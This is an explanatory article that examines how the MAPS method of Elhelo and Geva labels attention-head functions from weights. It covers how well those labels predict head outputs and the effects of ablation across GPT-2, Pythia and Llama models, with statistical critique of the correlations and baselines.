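# Testing whether attention-head labels read from weights predict what the heads do: the MAPS experiments of Amit Elhelo and Mor Geva

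## What a label read from the weights claims

MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS) is a method that uses the weights of a language model's attention heads to infer what the heads do, without running the model. An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network used in most current language models. It reads information from some positions in a text and writes a result to another. Amit Elhelo and Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University introduced MAPS in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. They posted the paper in December 2024, revised it in June 2025, and published it that July in the proceedings of ACL 2025, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

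Researchers have usually studied heads by running a model on chosen inputs and recording where each head attends or what it writes. Elhelo and Geva describe three problems with this method. A head may behave differently on different inputs, so a study of one task can miss much of what the head does. A complete survey would mean running the model over an enormous number of texts, perhaps its whole training corpus. And the texts that activate a head most strongly can mislead the people who interpret them. Weights avoid these problems because they stay the same whatever the model reads. But weights have no effect until the model runs, so a claim about a head's function based on weights alone is a prediction that researchers have to test on the running model. The criterion for passing that test depends on exactly what the claim is.

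### Tokens, the residual stream and the two halves of a head

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabularies of GPT-2, Pythia and Phi-2 hold about 50,000 tokens each, and that of Llama-3.1 about 130,000. The embedding matrix E has one row per token, and each row is a vector of d numbers. At each position, the model starts with the row for the token there, and every layer adds its results to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and treat it as a channel that carries information between layers. A layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. At the end, the unembedding matrix U converts the final vector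 into one score per token, and a higher score makes a token more likely to come next.

Two matrices describe each head. The query-key matrix, W_QK, determines how much weight the head gives to each position it can read, and these attention weights add up to one. The value-output matrix, W_VO, determines what the head writes, given what it attends to. The output of a head at position i is

y_i = Σ_j a_ij · x_j · W_VO

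where x_j is the vector at position j and a_ij is the attention weight that position i gives to position j. As Elhage and colleagues stress, the choice of positions is separable from the transformation of what the head finds there. *Contribution Weights* (2026), a later analysis of self-attention, divides the head in the same way, into a weighted sum over positions and a low-rank linear map over the numbers in each vector. MAPS uses only the map, W_VO. It leaves out W_QK, and also the head's bias terms, which are constants that the head adds regardless of input.

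W_VO is a d-by-d matrix, but it is low-rank because it is the product of two thin matrices. Everything that passes through a head is therefore limited to a small number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues give 64 or 128 as common sizes, whereas the residual stream of a large model can have thousands of dimensions.

### From a weight matrix to a label

W_VO maps vectors to vectors, which nobody can read directly. A vocabulary projection translates it into scores over tokens, with the embedding matrix on one side and the unembedding matrix on the other:

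M = E · W_VO · U

The row of M for "France" is the embedding of "France" multiplied by W_VO and then by U. It contains a score for every token in the vocabulary. If "Paris" has one of the highest scores, the head's weights turn the embedding of "France" into a vector that the unembedding matrix would convert into a high score for "Paris". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, M has 2.5 billion entries for a single head, so one needs a way to select the entries that matter.

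Elhelo and Geva select them with relations. A relation is an operation defined by source-target pairs of tokens, such as country to capital, with pairs like (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo). For each pair in the relation's dataset, one takes the source token's row of M, finds the k tokens with the highest scores and checks whether the target is among them. The static score is the share of pairs that pass:

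static score = (number of pairs whose target is in the top k) / (number of pairs)

For GPT-2 xl, Pythia and Phi-2, k is 10 for most relations and 1 for the two copying relations, in which the target is the source token itself. For the Llama-3.1 models, k is 25 and 3 respectively. Llama-3.1's larger vocabulary contains more tokens for the same concept (its tokens for "water" include German and Spanish words), and these can push a correct target out of a short list. Relative to vocabulary size, the two settings are nearly equal, since 10 out of 50,000 and 25 out of 130,000 are both about one in 5,000.

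A head receives the label for a relation when its static score reaches 15%. The Pythia dataset for country to capital has 32 pairs, so a head needs only five correct pairs (15.6%) to get the label and can miss the other 27. The best head in Pythia 12B scores 97%, or 31 of the 32 pairs. That model has 31 heads with the country-to-capital label, and the label alone does not distinguish a head that barely qualifies from one that is nearly perfect. A test that uses the static scores is therefore more informative than one that uses only the labels.

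Some heads lower a token's score instead of raising it, so Elhelo and Geva also compute a suppression variant of every relation. They reverse the sign of each row and check whether the target is among the top k of the result. A head labelled as suppressing capitals has weights that lower the score of "Paris" given "France". GPT-2 xl has 60 heads with the ordinary country-to-capital label and 19 with the suppression label.

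In the other refinement, Elhelo and Geva pass the embeddings through the first layer's layer normalisation and MLP before applying W_VO to compute M. They do this because that MLP has already altered the vector by the time it reaches a head in a later layer. They skip the step for heads in layer 0, which come before the MLP, and for all of Llama-3.1 70B, where they observed better results without it. The Llama exception is a small piece of tuning, and anyone applying MAPS to a new model will have to decide whether to include the step.

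### The pairs, and what they let through

The datasets cover 20 relations in four categories: algorithmic (word to first letter, for example), knowledge (country to capital), linguistic (adjective to comparative) and translation from English into French and Spanish. Elhelo and Geva took the pairs from Wikidata, a word-frequency list and earlier research datasets, and added pairs generated by ChatGPT, which they validated by hand. They put a space before each word, which makes the tokenizer more likely to keep it whole, and then kept only pairs in which both words are single tokens. They also discarded any dataset with 30 pairs or fewer. The filtering removes different relations for different tokenizers, so no model has labels for all 20. It also favors common words, because tokenizers tend to split rare ones.

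A head can get a high static score for a relation even if its output doesn't depend on the input. Imagine a head that promotes the same ten capitals whatever token it reads. If all ten are in the Pythia dataset, the head ranks the target in the top ten for 10 of the 32 pairs, scores 31% and earns the country-to-capital label. The problem is worse for relations with few distinct targets. In noun to pronoun, the targets are a handful of pronouns, so a head that always promoted pronouns could score close to 100%. In a separate analysis of GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, Elhelo and Geva counted how many different tokens come first in at least one row of M. The number generally falls in later layers, which suggests that many heads there map a wide range of inputs to a small set of outputs. One could detect such heads by shuffling the targets, so that France goes with Cairo and Egypt with Paris, and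 computing the score again, but the paper reports no such comparison. A head that really maps each country to its own capital should do much worse on the shuffled pairs.

### A conditional statement and its two predictions

A country-to-capital label means that if the head attends to "France", it promotes "Paris". The label doesn't specify when the head attends to "France", because M doesn't include W_QK. A head could therefore fit the label perfectly and hardly ever attend to a country. Elhage and colleagues read the matrix in the same way. In the one-layer models they studied, for a given amount of attention, a source token's effect on the output depends only on that token.

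In a deeper model, the label also holds only to the extent that the vector a head reads still resembles the one used to build M. By the time a middle-layer head reads the position of "France", earlier layers have added information from the surrounding text, so the resemblance may be lost.

The formula for a head's output shows both conditions. Suppose a head puts all its attention on "France", so that a_ij is one for that position and zero elsewhere, and the vector there is exactly the one used in M. Multiplying the output by U then gives the "France" row of M (apart from the bias terms), so the top k tokens must be the same. If the attention spreads over other positions, or the vector changes, the two lists can differ. Heads with high static scores should therefore also tend to promote the right targets while the model reads a prompt, and the agreement should be closest when the experimenter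 forces the head to attend only to the source token. Elhelo and Geva found mostly strong correlations of this kind.

The prediction about task performance requires more assumptions. If the model uses these heads to complete "The capital of France is", then setting their outputs to zero should reduce its accuracy on such prompts. Accuracy should fall more than when the same number of random heads are removed, and it should fall less on tasks for other relations. For this to happen, the heads must attend to the country in that particular prompt, later layers must preserve what the heads write, and no other part of the model can supply the answer in their place. A failed prediction would be weak evidence against a label, because any of these assumptions might be wrong. A successful one supports the claim that the model depends on the labelled heads for the task, which is stronger than the conditional.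 For most relations, removing the labelled heads did reduce accuracy more than removing random ones.

### A check with random matrices

The threshold may be so low that almost any matrix would pass, a possibility we can consider before running any model. The chance of passing is hard to calculate because the ranks are not independent. Countries have similar embeddings and capitals have similar unembeddings, so a matrix that happens to raise one capital for one country will tend to raise other capitals for other countries. If the ranks were independent and uniformly distributed, each Pythia pair would have a one in 5,000 chance of success, and five successes out of 32 would essentially never occur.

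Elhelo and Geva therefore scored random matrices. For each layer, they drew one matrix per head from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the layer's real W_VO matrices. They kept the model's own embeddings and unembeddings. In five of the six models, no random matrix received a label. In GPT-2 xl, five did, compared with 250 of the trained model's 1,200 heads. This rules out a lenient threshold as the explanation for the labels, which depend on something that training put into W_VO.

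Elhelo and Geva were worried more specifically that the scores might reflect the similarity of token embeddings and not a function of the head. The random-matrix baseline is less convincing on this point. A pair's score under a random matrix is a sum of random draws, weighted by the numbers in the two tokens' vectors. If the draws have a mean of zero, the expected score is zero for every pair, however close "France" and "Paris" lie to each other, so the random matrix removes the effect of that similarity. A trained head that passed its input through almost unchanged would preserve it, and might rank "Paris" highly for "France" because the two vectors are alike. The conditional would still be true of such a head, but "maps countries to capitals" would be a poor description of it. Scoring the identity matrix in place of W_VO would show how many pairs pass on similarity alone.

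As the paper describes them, the random matrices also differ from real heads in rank. They have "the same shape as" W_VO, d by d, and a matrix of independent normal draws has full rank. The rank of a real W_VO cannot exceed the inner dimension of its head, which is smaller than d. It is hard to say whether low-rank random matrices would receive more labels, but the fairer comparison is easy to make by multiplying two thin random matrices.

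### Which models received labels and which received tests

Elhelo and Geva labelled heads in six models but report inference tests for only five. The sixth, Phi-2, appears in neither the correlation results nor the removal results, although the abstract describes an evaluation "across 6 popular LLMs". The only evidence for Phi-2's labels is the random-matrix check and whatever can be inferred from the other models.

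| Model | Relations with a dataset | k (copying / other) | Country-capital pairs | Pairs needed for the label | Heads with that label | Inference tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 18 | 1 / 10 | 43 | 7 | 60 | Yes |
| Phi-2 | 18 | 1 / 10 | 43 | 7 | 17 | No |
| Pythia 6.9B | 15 | 1 / 10 | 32 | 5 | 26 | Yes |
| Pythia 12B | 15 | 1 / 10 | 32 | 5 | 31 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 19 | 3 / 25 | 45 | 7 | 5 | Yes |
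| Llama-3.1 70B | 19 | 3 / 25 | 45 | 7 | 26 | Yes |

The counts of labelled heads are not strictly comparable across rows, because the pairs, the value of k and the total number of heads all vary. In a separate part of the paper, GPT-4o writes free-form descriptions of heads from their most prominent mappings. These descriptions do not depend on the 20 relations or the 15% threshold, and they need a different kind of check.

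## Comparing the labels with head outputs on prompts

Elhelo and Geva test whether heads with high static scores promote the right targets on real prompts. They compute a second score for every head from the vector it writes during a run, then correlate this score with the static one.

### The procedure

For a single relation, the steps are these:

1. Put each source token at the end of a prompt. Elhelo and Geva use four templates, one of which turns the pair (England, London) into "This is a document about England".
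2. Run the model and record the output y of every head at the last position, where the source token stands.
3. Multiply y by the unembedding matrix U to get a score for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Check whether the target is among the top k tokens, with the same k as for the static score. For a suppression label, reverse the signs first.
5. Compute the share of pairs that pass:

inference score = (number of pairs whose target is in the top k of y · U) / (number of pairs)

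6. Correlate the inference scores with the static scores across all the heads in the model.

Elhelo and Geva use the template to put other words in front of the source word, even though those words add nothing about England. Language models tend to put a lot of attention on the first token of a text, whatever it is, so a source word fed in alone would attract attention for that reason. Researchers call this tendency the attention sink.

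Anyone repeating the test also has to decide how to handle the bias terms that M leaves out. Elhelo and Geva compute the recorded output by multiplying the head's intermediate result, which already includes the value bias, by the output weights, and they don't add the output bias. The value bias can therefore make the two scores differ slightly even when a head reads exactly the vector that M assumes.

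Elhelo and Geva don't say which correlation coefficient they used. The usual candidates are Pearson's, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and Spearman's, which does the same for ranks. They cite a statistics tutorial, *Correlation Coefficients* (2018) by Schober, Boer and Schwarte, for their use of the word "strong", but the tutorial covers both coefficients. "Correlation" on its own normally means Pearson's, so they more likely used that.

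Elhelo and Geva seem to have pooled the four templates, with each head appearing four times, judging by the p-values. In Pythia 6.9B, which has 1,024 heads, the weakest correlation for any suppression label is 0.08, and the largest p-value is 3.6 × 10⁻⁷. A correlation of 0.08 would have a p-value of about 0.01 with 1,024 data points and about 3 × 10⁻⁷ with 4,096, which nearly matches. Each head's four data points share one static score and are not independent, so the p-values are too small. This hardly matters, since a small p-value here is only evidence against a correlation of zero, and a correlation slightly above zero would still be unsatisfactory.

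### Attention to the source alone, and attention to the whole prompt

Elhelo and Geva compute the inference score under two conditions. In the condition without context, they force the source token to attend only to itself. In the condition with context, the head attends normally and may put most of its attention on "document" or on the first token of the prompt.

Forcing the attention removes W_QK from the comparison. Both scores then apply the same W_VO and U, and apart from the value bias they differ only in the starting vector. One starts from the vector that reaches the head at "England", and the other from the embedding used to build M. The correlation without context therefore mainly measures how well the embedding substitutes for the vector found deeper in the model.

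Both scores use U, so their agreement is not evidence that a vocabulary projection is the right way to read a head. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes the main limitation of such projections as their assumption that the model's internal vectors lie in the same space as its output vocabulary. A head in an early layer might write information in a form that only a later head can use. Its static and inference scores could then agree at zero even though the head did something important.

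With context, a head can also fail the test because it attends to other tokens, which doesn't refute its label. But this condition is more informative about what heads do in practice, because their attention isn't fixed in ordinary use.

### What the correlations look like

In Llama-3.1 8B, most relations have correlations of 0.71 to 0.95 without context, and many of these correlations are about as high with context. The table lists some strong and some weak results, along with the highest static score of any head in the model.

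| Model | Label | Without context | With context | Highest static score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Work to location | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Pythia 12B | Country to capital | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Copying | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 xl | Name copying | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
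| GPT-2 xl | Word to last letter | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 xl | Noun to pronoun (suppression) | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Country to capital (suppression) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Noun to pronoun (suppression) | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Year to following (suppression) | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

When prompts have no context, the embedding is a good substitute for a head's actual input for most relations, even in models with dozens of layers. This result was not guaranteed, and it is the best support this experiment gives to MAPS.

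The results with context are less uniform. Scores for knowledge relations remain high, with country to capital at 0.88 or above in GPT-2 xl and both Pythia models. Scores for the copying relations and several linguistic ones fall much further in these three models. Elhelo and Geva take such drops as a sign that a head may switch its operation depending on the context, which would fit their finding that many heads have several labels. A simpler possible explanation is that the head attends to another token and writes the output its weights produce for that token. One could distinguish between these explanations by measuring how much attention each head gives to the source token and checking whether heads with low inference scores give it less. The paper does not report this breakdown.

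For a few labels the correlation rises with context, most sharply for suppressing the following year in Pythia 6.9B. Forced attention can make a head act on a token it would normally ignore. If some heads with static scores near zero suppress the next year only when forced to attend to the current one, then letting them attend freely would stop the suppression and bring the two scores closer together. The published figures are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

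Elhelo and Geva point out that some of the low correlations belong to relations that no head implements fully, which they infer from low maximum static scores. For example, the best head for work to location in Llama-3.1 8B gets only 10% of the pairs right, so no head in that model has the label, and the correlation of 0.44 does not test whether labels are correct. A more extreme case is the suppression of homophones in GPT-2 xl, where the correlations are 0.10 and 0.04 and the best head has a static score of 0.01, or one pair out of 91. The static scores vary so little that one pair matched by chance can determine the correlations.

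This is true of correlation in general. The statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman pointed out that two methods of measurement will correlate well if the samples vary widely in whatever is being measured, and *A Nondestructive Indirect Approach to Long-Term Wood Moisture Monitoring* restates this. Conversely, a narrow range of scores tends to lower the correlation even if the method works.

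Low maximum scores don't explain every weak correlation. In Llama-3.1 70B, one head has a static score of 0.46 for suppressing pronouns, and seven heads have the label, yet the correlation is only 0.33 without context. The weights and the outputs disagree here, so the labels for that relation deserve less trust than the others. The correlation can also be high when the static scores are tiny. For the suppression of French translations in Llama-3.1 8B, it is 0.74 without context, although the best head gets only two of 32 pairs.

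### One template and four

The December 2024 version of the paper used only the template "This is a document about". The June 2025 revision added the other three. Comparing the two versions gives a rough idea of how much the results depend on the prompt.

Without context, the correlations hardly depend on the choice of templates. For GPT-2 xl, no relation's correlation changed by more than 0.02 between the versions. With context, some correlations changed much more. Noun to pronoun rose from 0.47 to 0.68, word to first letter from 0.53 to 0.69, and name copying in Pythia 6.9B from 0.47 to 0.62. The static scores are the same in both versions because the weights are the same, so the change must come from the inference scores. If the coefficient is Pearson's, a pooled correlation cannot exceed the highest correlation for a single template, so at least one of the new templates must have given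 0.68 or more for noun to pronoun, far above the original's 0.47.

The revision is an improvement, since a result from one template might have been due to that template's wording. But pooling hides the spread that the comparison shows. A separate correlation for each template would show whether 0.68 reflects four similar results or an average of strong and weak ones.

Other ways of scoring heads may be just as sensitive. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) compares how much each head contributes to biased answers when the model answers directly and when it reasons step by step first. For a Qwen model, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.29 to 0.49 after a correction for noise. This estimate is rough at best, because it is based on nine step-by-step examples.

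### Sources that the tokenizer splits

A label would be of limited use if it applied only to countries whose names are single tokens. Elhelo and Geva therefore collected new pairs in which the source has several tokens and the target has one, and used them to repeat the experiment on GPT-2 xl and the two Pythia models.

The static scores still come from the single-token pairs, because M has no row for a longer name. The test therefore checks whether a head's weights predict its behavior on words that were not used to label it. It is also more demanding than the main test because the embedding at the last token of a split name represents only a fragment of the name, and earlier layers have to add the rest before a head can map the name to its capital.

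The first version covered three relations. The revision covers 11 for each Pythia model and 10 for GPT-2 xl, for a total of 64 comparisons across both conditions. Elhelo and Geva count 53 in which the correlation is similar to or higher than the single-token one. Their published figures, rounded to two decimals, give 52 if "similar" means a drop of at most 0.05, and the difference is probably due to rounding. The largest drop is for year to following in GPT-2 xl, from 0.95 to 0.82 without context. For country to capital, the correlation without context barely changes in any of the three models and is never below 0.93.

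Single-token and multi-token correlations can be similar even when both are low. For copying in Pythia 6.9B with context, they are 0.34 and 0.32. This counts as a success, and in one sense it is, because the label predicts the head's outputs about as well for split words as for whole ones, though it predicts neither well. The correlation for word to last letter in Pythia 12B falls from 0.11 to 0.09, which also counts as a success. By the rounded figures, 11 of the 12 larger drops occur without context, where most correlations start above 0.8 and have more room to fall.

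The single-token figures in this comparison come from the December 2024 version. For copying in Pythia 6.9B with context, the correlation is 0.34 here but 0.45 in the revised main results. It seems that Elhelo and Geva added relations to the multi-token test but kept the single template.

These results also help to clarify how the condition without context was run. Elhelo and Geva say that the head under study attends only to the source token, but not whether the heads in earlier layers are restricted too. If they were, the last fragment of a country's name would receive no information from the earlier fragments, and a correlation of 0.93 for its capital would be very hard to explain. Most likely, the earlier layers ran normally or the restriction allowed attention to the whole name. If the earlier layers ran normally, "without context" is slightly misleading, since the vector that the head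 reads may already contain information from other words in the prompt.

### How a high correlation can mislead

In an invented example, five heads have static scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0 for some relation, and inference scores of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0. The correlation is exactly 1, even though the static scores are too high by a factor of two as a measure of what each active head does. At the 15% threshold, three heads get the label from their static scores, but only two would get it from their outputs.

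Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. Researchers who compare medical instruments have dealt with this problem for decades. *Is intra-bladder pressure measurement a reliable indicator for raised intra-abdominal pressure?* cites Bland and Altman's remark that they would be amazed to find no correlation between two methods designed to measure the same thing. The remark applies here too, because the static and inference scores share two of their three matrices.

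Bland and Altman's alternative is to look at the differences. *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments*, a systematic review, gives their formula for the limits of agreement:

limits = mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

In the invented example, the mean difference is 0.14 and the limits are about −0.19 and 0.47, which is a poor result for scores that run from 0 to 1. The formula assumes that the differences are roughly normal and equally spread at all score levels, which is unlikely for head scores. For MAPS, it would be better to plot the two scores against each other and report the mean difference for the labelled heads only.

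It is useful to examine the labelled heads separately because almost all the others have a static score of zero. In Llama-3.1 8B, only 19 of the 1,024 heads have a static score above zero for country to capital. In a hypothetical model of the same size, 1,020 heads score zero on both measures, and the other four have static scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and inference scores of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, respectively. The two measures rank these four heads in opposite orders, but the correlation across all heads is still 0.81, the same value that the first version of the paper reported for country to capital in Llama-3.1 8B without context. Spearman's coefficient would be above 0.99.

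So a correlation of 0.8 shows that the labels separate a few active heads from a large inactive majority, which a method that picked heads at random would not do. But it doesn't show that a head with a static score of 60% is more active than one with 30%. Testing that would require the correlation among the labelled heads alone, which Elhelo and Geva don't report.

Both scores are also totals, so they can match even if the head gets different pairs right in each test. A head in Pythia 12B might rank the right capital highly for five of the 32 countries according to its weights, and for five other countries when the model runs. Both scores would be 16%. There is little room for this with the best head in that model, which has 31 correct pairs, because any two sets of 31 out of 32 share at least 30. The risk is greatest for heads near the threshold. It is easy to check by counting the pairs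 that pass both the static test and the test at inference.

The correlation also wouldn't reveal a head that promotes the same ten capitals whatever its input, because this would inflate its static and inference scores equally. Detecting such a head would require computing both scores with shuffled targets as well.

The choice of prompts further limits what the comparison can show. "This is a document about England" does not call for a capital, and London would be an odd next word. If a head promotes London anyway, its label has passed a fairly strict test, but the model may not use what the head writes. If the head does nothing, it may be active only on prompts that call for the relation, as one name-copying head in GPT-2 small appears to be. Elhelo and Geva also record the output at the source word, so a head can succeed with context only if it attends from "England" to "England" itself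 or to a token that produces the same result. In "The capital of England is", the model predicts the next word at "is", so a head that supplies the answer there has to attend from "is" to "England". A head that did this reliably, but never attended to the country from the country's own position, would have an inference score near zero.

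## Removing the heads and measuring the matching task

A head can promote the right capital without affecting the model's answer, because later layers may not use its output. In a second experiment, Elhelo and Geva therefore switch off, or ablate, the heads with the highest static scores and count how many answers the model then gets wrong.

### The procedure

For a single relation, the steps are these:

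1. Write a prompt that calls for the relation, such as "The capital of France is", and make one copy for each source in the relation's dataset. Three of the 13 tasks use a plain sentence like this. The other ten include worked examples, such as "lovely-> lovelier; edgy-> edgier;" before a new adjective.
2. Rank the model's heads by their static scores for the relation.
3. Set the output of the top head to zero at the last position of the prompt, and record the model's answer with greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token.
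4. Add the next head and run the prompts again. Continue until every head with a static score above zero is off, or until the number reaches 150 (250 in Llama-3.1 70B). Stop early if accuracy falls to zero.
5. Switch off the same number of heads chosen at random from the rest of the model, and average the accuracy over five such draws.
6. Switch off the ranked heads again and measure accuracy on up to five control tasks, which call for other relations.

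For a task to serve as a control, fewer than 15% of the target relation's heads may also belong to the control relation, and the intact model's accuracy on the two tasks must differ by less than 20 percentage points. The overlap rule is reasonable, since removing a head that serves two relations should harm both tasks. But because of this rule, the control tasks can show only that the ablation spares unrelated abilities, not that the heads specialise in one relation.

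In "The capital of France is", the experiment zeroes the heads only at "is", so they still work at "France". If one of them adds information about Paris there, a later head that hasn't been zeroed can carry it to "is". The experiment therefore tests for heads that deliver the answer at the end of the prompt, not those that write it at the source word.

### Capitals in Pythia 12B

The intact Pythia 12B names the right capital for 31 of the 32 countries, an accuracy of 0.97. When Elhelo and Geva remove the 75 ranked heads, out of 1,440 in the model, it gets none right. When they remove 75 random heads instead, accuracy averages 0.95 over five draws, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Removing the ranked heads barely changes accuracy on the two control tasks (0.89 before, 0.90 after).

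The random draws rule out the explanation that performance fell simply because 75 heads were removed, and the control tasks make general damage unlikely. So the 75 heads chosen using the static scores, which are computed from the weights alone, include some that the model needs for this task.

When accuracy falls to zero, the model's wrong answers would help show what it has lost, but the paper doesn't list them. Answering "Cairo" for France would mean the model had lost the link between a country and its own capital, which is what the label describes. Answering "a" might mean it had lost the tendency to name a capital at all.

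### Strong effects, weak effects and none

The table shows some of the other results. "Labelled" is the number of heads with the label for that relation.

| Model | Task | Labelled | Removed | Intact | Ranked heads off | Random heads off | Control tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | Country to capital | 31 | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 → 0.90 |
| GPT-2 xl | Country to capital | 60 | 38 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.71 → 0.72 |
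| GPT-2 xl | Object to superclass | 17 | 99 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Country to capital | 5 | 19 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.92 → 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Word to first letter | 15 | 150 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.98 → 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Noun to pronoun | 8 | 35 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 → 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | English to Spanish | 3 | 54 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 → 0.97 |
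| Llama-3.1 70B | Name copying | 14 | 205 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.97 → 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Product by company | 3 | 59 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 → 0.77 |

Removing 19 heads reduces the number of capitals Llama-3.1 8B gets right from 40 to 10. But removing the heads for noun to pronoun has no effect on the matching task in that model or in Llama-3.1 70B, where Elhelo and Geva switch off 154 heads. The prompt may be partly responsible. Its worked examples contain "she", "he", "they" and "it", so the model could use heads with no pronoun label to pick its answer from the examples. A prompt without examples would test this.

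Several of the small changes in accuracy are a difference of one answer. Product by company has 39 pairs in the Llama models, so a fall from 0.67 to 0.64 means 25 correct answers instead of 26. The apparent improvement in English to Spanish is one extra correct answer out of 34. Elhelo and Geva write that in 9 of 11 relations the drops in Llama-3.1 exceed those for both random heads and control tasks. This count matches the 8B model only if it includes product by company, where the 8B model's accuracy falls from 0.54 to 0.51, which is also a difference of one answer.

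The copying result for Pythia 12B changed between versions of the paper. In the December 2024 version, the intact model scored 0.65, which fell to 0.34 without the ranked heads and, oddly, rose to 0.79 without random ones. In the revision, the intact model scored 1.00, which fell to 0.68 without the ranked heads. Elhelo and Geva posted the revision without a note on what had changed. Greedy decoding is deterministic, so the intact model's accuracy depends only on the model, the pairs, the prompt and the scoring rule. The static scores are the same in both versions, which suggests that the model and the pairs did not change. The results for capitals also stayed the same, so a new copying prompt is a more likely cause than a new scoring rule.

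The old figures look like the product of a bad prompt. Llama-3.1 70B scored only 0.42 on copying words in that version, although it copied names almost perfectly. The new baseline is more believable, but it makes the effect smaller, with the ranked heads accounting for 32% of the model's correct answers instead of 48%.

### Labelled heads and removed heads

Elhelo and Geva say they remove the heads that MAPS classifies as implementing a relation, but in most cases they remove many more. Any head with a static score above zero is eligible for removal, even if it falls below the 15% threshold for the label. For capitals in Pythia 12B, they remove 75 heads, though only 31 have the label. For copying in Llama-3.1 8B, they remove 150 heads, though only two have the label, and a head can qualify by copying one token out of 450. They also remove 34 heads for object to superclass in that model, where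 no head has the label.

Most of the results therefore show that the model depends on something in a larger group of heads, which includes the labelled heads and others whose weights match the relation only slightly. The unlabelled heads might account for much of the behavior, so these results don't show that the labelled heads cause it.

Capitals in GPT-2 xl are an exception, and they provide the experiment's most direct evidence that labelled heads matter for their task. Sixty heads have the label, and the procedure removes heads in order of score, so the first 38 removed all had it. Accuracy reached zero after those 38 were removed, while removing 38 random heads barely reduced it.

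Removing the wider group is also useful because, if labelled heads share their work with weaker ones, the weaker ones may supply the answer when the labelled ones are off. The best solution is to report accuracy after each removal, which would show the effect of removing the labelled heads alone. In Pythia 12B, the procedure already reaches a point where only the 31 labelled heads are off, but the published tables give only the result at the end of the run. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which compares reasoning in people and language models, uses a similar design and repeats its ablation for every number of heads up to half the model's total. Removing heads 32 to 75 while leaving the labelled ones on would also be worthwhile.

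### Whether the baselines are fair

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) checks the standard ablation method on GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. The same checks also apply directly to MAPS.

One of them concerns where the code sets the zeros. A layer joins the outputs of its heads and multiplies them by a shared output matrix, which mixes them. Code that zeroes a slice of the layer's final output therefore removes part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. Huang found this mistake in an existing program. The effects it measured for individual heads correlated at only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists of important heads had no head in common. Elhelo and Geva don't describe this detail of their code. But if it had this mistake, removing the ranked heads would do about as little harm as removing random ones, so the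 results for capitals are good evidence against it.

MAPS finds most of its labelled heads in the middle and upper layers, while the random heads come from anywhere in the model. The comparison is therefore unfair if heads in some layers matter more for every task. To address this, Huang adds a second baseline with the same number of heads from each layer as the selected set, and measures the fall in the log-probability of the right answer (the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives it). In GPT-2 small, removing five selected heads lowered it by an average of 0.412 each, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for layer-matched ones. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, random heads had a larger effect than layer-matched ones, at 0.080 compared with 0.054. Matching by layer could thus make the MAPS results look either better or worse, but it is unlikely to close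 the gap between 0.00 and 0.95.

Closer results need more draws. Huang computes a p-value as

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random draws and k is the number that do at least as much damage as the selected heads. With five draws, p can't be lower than 1/6, or about 0.17, however strong the effect. With 1,000 draws it can reach 0.001. For verb to past tense in GPT-2 xl, accuracy is 0.18 without the ranked heads and 0.38 without random ones, but the standard deviation of the random draws is also 0.18. Five draws are too few to settle a case like that.

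Huang removes each head once and computes all 1,000 draws by averaging those effects, which takes little compute. That shortcut would not work for MAPS, because removing 75 heads together may have a different effect from the sum of removing each one separately, so each draw would need its own run. For 32 countries, 1,000 draws come to 32,000 short prompts, which is still feasible for a 12B model.

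Removing random heads can also lower accuracy, from 0.52 to 0.25 in one Pythia 6.9B task. In that task, removing the ranked heads would be evidence about them only if accuracy fell well below 0.25.

### Gaps in the control tasks

Some results have no control task because no other relation met the two conditions. This happens in Pythia 6.9B and GPT-2 xl. In GPT-2 xl, copying, country to language and verb to past tense have no control task, and six of the other seven tasks have only one. Heads in GPT-2 xl often have several labels, which makes it hard to find relations with little overlap.

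Removing the heads sometimes also lowers accuracy on the control tasks that do exist. In GPT-2 xl, removing the heads for object to superclass lowers accuracy from 0.71 to 0.32 on the matching task and from 0.71 to 0.41 on the control task, so those heads evidently do something more general. For word to first letter in Llama-3.1 8B, average accuracy on the five control tasks falls from 0.98 to 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.35. Since accuracy can't exceed 1, at least one of the five must have fallen to about 0.4 or lower.

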